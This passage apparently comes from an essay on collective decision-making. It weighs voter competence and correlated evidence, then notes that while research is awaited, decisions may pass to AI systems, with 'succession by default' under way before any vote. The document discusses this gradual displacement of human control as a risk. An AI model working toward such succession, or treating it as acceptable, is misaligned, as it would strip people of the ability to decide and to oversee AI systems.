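The ranking depends on the assumed figures, and five independent programmes would be hard to find. Still, better shared evidence can make voters both more competent and less correlated in their votes, because the variation in their competence comes from misleading evidence. Separating the voters more than halves the correlation but leaves the majority exactly as reliable as when everyone hears the same three advisers.

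The main drawback of gathering better evidence is that it takes time. While a country waits for research results, companies and governments may hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and succession by default could be well under way before anyone votes. Postponing the vote therefore makes sense only if people can keep the "no" option open in the meantime.
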